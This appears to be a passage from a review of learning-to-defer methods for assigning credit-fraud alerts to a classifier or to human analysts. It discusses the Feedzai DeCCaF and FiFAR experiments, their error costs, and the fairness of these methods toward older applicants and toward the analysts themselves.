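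Zhang and colleagues partly address the problem of unknown truth by training on consensus labels, which a program infers from several experts' verdicts and the classifier's predictions. A fraud team with one verdict per alert would have to pay for additional reviews to use this method. Both this method and the one by Nguyen and colleagues were built for accuracy, and their tests treat all kinds of mistakes equally.

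The Feedzai follow-up by Pearson and colleagues keeps DeCCaF's cost weights and batch solver but also deals with changing data. When fraudsters try something new, estimates based on old cases may be wrong and overconfident, so Pearson and colleagues measure how unfamiliar each application is. One of their two methods makes estimates for unfamiliar cases more cautious by moving the classifier's output towards 50% and the estimate for each analyst towards that analyst's average accuracy. The other sends sufficiently unfamiliar cases straight to people, with priority given to analysts with the best overall records, and uses learning to defer for the rest. The 2026 paper reports that both methods outperformed the best existing ones in fraud detection and gave better-calibrated estimates.

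Pearson's thesis reports detailed figures for an earlier version of the experiments. Pearson added random noise to the features of a fifth of the test alerts. Five simulated analysts were available to review 40% of the alerts. With the most noise, ordinary learning to defer had an error cost of 5.89 per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. Sending unfamiliar cases straight to people reduced this by 18%, to 4.83, and the more cautious estimates reduced it to 5.48. When the noise affected only numerical features, the figures were 5.07, 5.06 and 4.93, in the same order, and the differences were well within the margin of error.

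In a wider set of tests, ordinary learning to defer usually beat rejection learning when there was little noise, but rejection learning won about 78% of the time when noise was medium or high. In those noisier tests, recognising that a case was strange was more useful than knowing each analyst's strengths. The simulation's design somewhat favours this result, because the classifier has to work from the altered data while a simulated analyst's decision still starts from the correct answer. Real analysts facing a new kind of fraud would not have the correct answer to start from.

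## What the experiments show about error costs and fairness

In the first Feedzai experiments, choosing analysts by predicted skill usually cost more than choosing them at random. The researchers published these results with the dataset in *FiFAR*, where they compared four ways of deciding the test month's applications:

- The model alone declines every application that scores above its threshold.
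- Rejection learning sorts each batch by score, declines the top 5% automatically, gives the next-highest applications to random analysts until their time runs out, and accepts the rest.
- Greedy assignment predicts how likely each analyst is to make each kind of mistake, and gives each referred case in turn to the available analyst with the lowest predicted cost.
- Batch-wide assignment uses the same predictions, but a solver looks for the lowest total cost over the whole batch.

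The cost of a method is the number of frauds it missed in the test month plus λ times the number of honest applicants it declined. With the mixed team, the results across the 16 workload settings were:

| Method | Error cost | Predictive equality |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| Random analysts | 746–768 | 0.29–0.30 |
| Greedy assignment | 773–790 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Batch-wide assignment | 765–789 | 0.32–0.37 |

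Adding random analysts cut the cost by 16% to 19%, and random assignment beat both skill-based methods in all 16 settings. The researchers suggest that the training data held too few frauds to estimate how each analyst handles them. The skill-based methods mostly avoided false positives and caught fewer frauds as a result, which is a bad trade-off when one missed fraud costs as much as turning away about 18 honest applicants.

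The batch-wide method adds up predicted costs directly, so it avoids the distortion that a missing factor causes in DeCCaF's sum. It still did worse than random assignment, which suggests that a correct formula helps little when the estimates are poor.

Reviewing more cases didn't help much either. With random analysts, the average cost was 757 when the team could review a fifth of each batch and 754 when it could review half. These costs exclude the analysts' pay, so a real company would almost certainly prefer the smaller workload.

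### What the fairness scores mean for older applicants

At a predictive equality of 0.33, a bank that declines 3% of honest younger applicants declines about 9% of honest applicants aged 50 or over. The rate for the older group would be about 10% at 0.29 and about 8% at 0.37. These disparities are all large, and the methods differ little by comparison.

The rejection rule helps explain why random analysts didn't make the system fairer. The model rejects everyone in the top 5% of scores, so no analyst can correct its mistake when one of them is an honest older applicant. Analysts mostly see applications that the model alone would have accepted. They save money by catching frauds among these, but they also turn away more honest people, and on average they are harsher on older ones.

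Assignment by predicted skill brought the ratio back to the model's level or slightly above it. According to the researchers, the prediction model had learned that analysts make more false positives on older customers' applications. The batch-wide method's error cost was between 6 and 34 higher than that of random assignment in the same setting. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between error cost and fairness, because none of the methods was designed to improve fairness and the improvement was a by-product of avoiding false positives.

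### Why the unfair team was the cheapest

The researchers also tested teams drawn from only one of the four analyst groups. With batches of 5,000 and a deferral rate of 50%, the results were as follows, with predictive equality in brackets:

| Team | Random analysts | Greedy | Batch-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 731 (0.31) | 757 (0.33) | 777 (0.35) |
| Model-agreeing | 814 (0.39) | 905 (0.40) | 784 (0.36) |
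| Sparse | 764 (0.29) | 758 (0.32) | 737 (0.34) |
| Unfair | 712 (0.20) | 712 (0.22) | 682 (0.24) |

Batch-wide assignment beat random assignment for every team except the standard one. The researchers attribute this to the other three teams being easier to model, because their decisions depend on one dominant feature or on fewer features. That is plausible, but it means the method's success depends on how simple the simulated analysts are, and real analysts may be harder to predict than the standard team.

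The unfair team had the lowest error costs and by far the worst fairness. Its fairness score of 0.20 means that honest older applicants were five times as likely as honest younger ones to be declined. Ease of modelling can't fully explain the low error costs, because this team also had the lowest error costs under random assignment, which doesn't model the analysts.

Another explanation comes from the simulation formula. An analyst who distrusts older applicants declines more honest ones, but the same term also makes that analyst less likely to accept an older fraudster. Fraud is about twice as common among older applicants, and missing a fraudster is expensive. The four groups have similar error rates overall, but the analysts here review only applications with fairly high scores, where older people are probably overrepresented, so prejudice against them saves money on these cases.

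Real analysts who are prejudiced against older customers are not necessarily better at catching older fraudsters, so the result provides little evidence about whether unfair analysts cost less in practice. It does show that a bank comparing teams by cost alone could pick the one that treats older customers worst.

### DeCCaF against other methods

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF in six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three cost ratios. The alert model wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applications at the lower alert rate and 15% at the higher one. Each scenario has its own team of nine simulated analysts, and the classifier and the analysts each get about a tenth of the alerts. A real company would probably let the classifier decide far more, since it costs almost nothing to run. Alves and colleagues fixed its share so that the test would depend on how well a method models all the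 analysts.

They ran each scenario 25 times, combining five random histories of who had reviewed which alert with five sets of workloads. DeCCaF had four competitors. Full rejection declines every alert, and "classifier only" leaves every decision to the classifier. Random assignment ignores skill. One-vs-all is the method by Rajeev Verma and colleagues, with a separate model for each analyst and greedy assignment. These are the average costs per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1:

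| Alert rate | λ | Full rejection | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

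In the second row, about 84 of every 100 alerts are legitimate, so declining all 100 costs 84 × 0.057 = 4.79. DeCCaF reduces the cost to 3.4, 0.23 less than one-vs-all. That difference equals the cost of wrongly declining about four legitimate applicants per 100 alerts, or of missing one fraud in every 435 alerts.

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in all six scenarios. In five of them, it beat one-vs-all in 76% to 100% of runs, which Alves and colleagues count as statistically significant. In the sixth, which had the lower alert rate and the lowest λ, it beat one-vs-all in 52% of runs and random assignment in 56%, so there was no clear winner.

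The significance test treats the 25 runs as independent, but they share the same analysts and the same test month, and each training history appears in five of them. The six teams also have identical feature weights and differ mainly in how often they err. The evidence is therefore narrower than 150 runs might suggest, because it comes from one set of nine decision-making styles.

The paper's abstract reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the method it is measured against. The table gives these averages over the six scenarios:

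| Compared with | DeCCaF's average saving |
|---|---|
| One-vs-all | 8.8% |
| Random assignment | 12.6% |
| Classifier only | 25.4% |
| Full rejection | 42.5% |

The baseline is almost certainly one-vs-all. Adding up the six costs before comparing them gives 8.2% instead of 8.8%, and rounding in the table could account for the remaining difference. For a company that now assigns alerts at random, the more relevant figure is 12.6%, though it ranges from 1% to 19% depending on the scenario.

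### Where the skill predictions failed

Alves and colleagues also checked whether the human expertise model could distinguish an analyst's correct decisions from wrong ones. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct decision a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At λ = 0.0114, the ROC-AUC was below 0.50, the value expected from guessing, for both DeCCaF and one-vs-all at both alert rates.

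DeCCaF nevertheless cost 15% less than random assignment in one of them. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can still gain by choosing well which alerts go to the classifier, whose estimates were reliable. At this λ the classifier declines almost every alert, since its cost is nearly the same as that of rejecting them all. Giving it the alerts most likely to be fraud would keep analysts from accepting them by mistake. That could lower the cost even if the system had no useful information about individual analysts.

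In the other scenarios, DeCCaF and one-vs-all ranked decisions about equally well. DeCCaF's probabilities were better calibrated at λ = 0.057 and one-vs-all's at λ = 0.285, though DeCCaF still had lower costs there. Only DeCCaF had the batch solver, so the experiment doesn't establish Alves and colleagues' conclusion that modelling the team jointly helps.

The earlier dataset experiments do isolate the solver's effect, since greedy and batch-wide assignment used the same predictions. The solver cut the model-agreeing team's cost from 905 to 784 but raised the standard team's from 757 to 777. A solver can evidently help a lot, but when the predictions are poor, it may just find the assignment that best fits their errors.

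### Whether the analysts' advantage is a finding

Even random assignment beat the classifier in all six scenarios, but much of this advantage comes from how Alves and colleagues built the teams, so it isn't necessarily evidence that analysts add something a model lacks. They drew a target cost for each analyst from a bell curve centred on the classifier's cost. They lowered any target above 70% of the cost of full rejection to that limit, reasoning that a bank wouldn't employ analysts who did worse than declining every alert.

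In the second row of the table, the limit would be 0.7 × 4.79 = 3.35, while the classifier's cost is 4.58, so almost every analyst would start with a target well below the classifier's cost. The classifier's cost is above the limit in four of the six scenarios, judging by the test-month figures, which are only a guide because Alves and colleagues fitted the analysts on the month before. In these four scenarios, the comparison with the classifier mostly reflects the targets the researchers set for the analysts.

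The limit matters little in the two scenarios with λ = 0.285, yet random assignment still had error costs about 13% lower than the classifier's. Changes in the data over time may partly explain this, because the classifier learned from earlier months, while a simulated analyst's decision starts from the correct answer in every month.

The comparisons with random assignment and one-vs-all are more informative because all three methods use the same analysts. They measure the benefit of better assignment, assuming real analysts differ as much as the simulated ones do.

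A low cost ratio (λ) also shifts the burden of errors from the bank to honest applicants, and the earlier results suggest that older applicants would bear more of it. At the lower alert rate, the simulated teams wrongly declined about 34% of legitimate alerts and missed 3% of frauds when λ was 0.0114. When λ was 0.285, they wrongly declined 19% of legitimate alerts and missed 49% of frauds.

Alves and colleagues gave all nine analysts a bias against older applicants, but they did not examine fairness and left adding fairness incentives to future work. Their results therefore show DeCCaF's savings but not how it treats older people. These teams would also be a poor test of whether assignment can avoid bias, since every analyst has a similar one.

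### Fairness results from other research

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies models that decide only when they are confident. On five datasets of images and text, accuracy on the decided cases rose on average as the models declined more cases. For the groups with the lowest accuracy, it often rose less and sometimes fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

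This happened because the models were often confidently wrong about the worst group. In one dataset, of chest X-rays, a model can learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the chest tube used to treat it. It may then be confident that an untreated patient, without a tube, is healthy, and never refer that patient to a doctor. Honest older applicants in FiFAR's top 5% are in a similar position.

Jones and colleagues found that the problem shrank when they trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group before it could abstain. They measured only the model's decisions, so human reviewers could make the final gap smaller or larger. Still, their results suggest that a bank should fix its alert model first rather than rely on analysts to correct it.

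Choosing reviewers with fairness in mind worked very well in one simulation. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a system to detect offensive Twitter posts by weighing the votes of a classifier and 20 simulated experts. Fifteen of the experts were less accurate on posts in African-American English, and five were less accurate on other posts. The "minimax" version of the system minimises the error for whichever group fares worse. The researchers then repeated the test with 170 real crowd workers. Accuracy was:

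| Reviewers | System | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Classifier alone | 96% | 86% |
| Simulated | Standard version | 97% | 89% |
| Simulated | Minimax version | 97% | 98% |
| Real | Classifier alone | 80% | 76% |
| Real | Standard version | 83% | 87% |
| Real | Minimax version | 83% | 87% |

The minimax version nearly closed the gap and also raised overall accuracy with simulated experts, but it made no difference with real workers. Both versions were more accurate than the classifier for both groups, but the four-point gap remained and now favoured the other group. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have needed more decisions from each person to learn what that person was good at. When the system used only some of the workers, it needed about 60 per post to match the classifier, whereas a fraud team usually has one analyst per alert.

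The simulated experts had large, regular biases that a system could learn, and much of the benefit disappeared when real people replaced them. This is a reason to be cautious about the Feedzai results as well.

Fairness is still a side issue in much of the newer work. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) introduces a deferral method and acknowledges that it has no explicit fairness constraints. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have largely studied fairness and deferral separately. Their system, PecMan, trains a separate model for each patient group and learns whether to use those models, a clinician or both. It needs to know patients' groups only during training, whereas the team describes the method by Madras and colleagues as needing this information in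 use. On several medical image datasets, PecMan achieved better combinations of accuracy, fairness and clinician workload than methods that address only fairness or only deferral. Nobody has reported a comparable test on fraud alerts with limits on each analyst's time.

### Fairness to the analysts

Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to analysts, because the best ones may get the hardest cases and, as Alves and colleagues warn, look worse in performance reviews. An analyst who is right on 90% of hard alerts could score lower than a colleague who is right on 94% of routine ones, even if she is better at both kinds.

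The human expertise model did no better than chance in two of the six scenarios. Comparing each analyst's record with the model's predictions to correct for difficulty would therefore be an unreliable way for a manager to decide bonuses.

The mix of cases people receive may also affect how well they work. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods often send people an unbalanced mix. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer diagnosis made up 3.2% of the training images, three methods referred about 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

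They then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. Participants who saw mostly one class, whichever it was, were less accurate on that class than those who saw a more balanced set. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers after seeing too many images of the same kind. An analyst who receives a long run of honest applicants might similarly start to suspect some of them. Professional fraud analysts are used to fraud being rare, so the effect could be weaker for them. The Feedzai simulations can't show this effect, because a simulated analyst's chance of error depends only on the current application.
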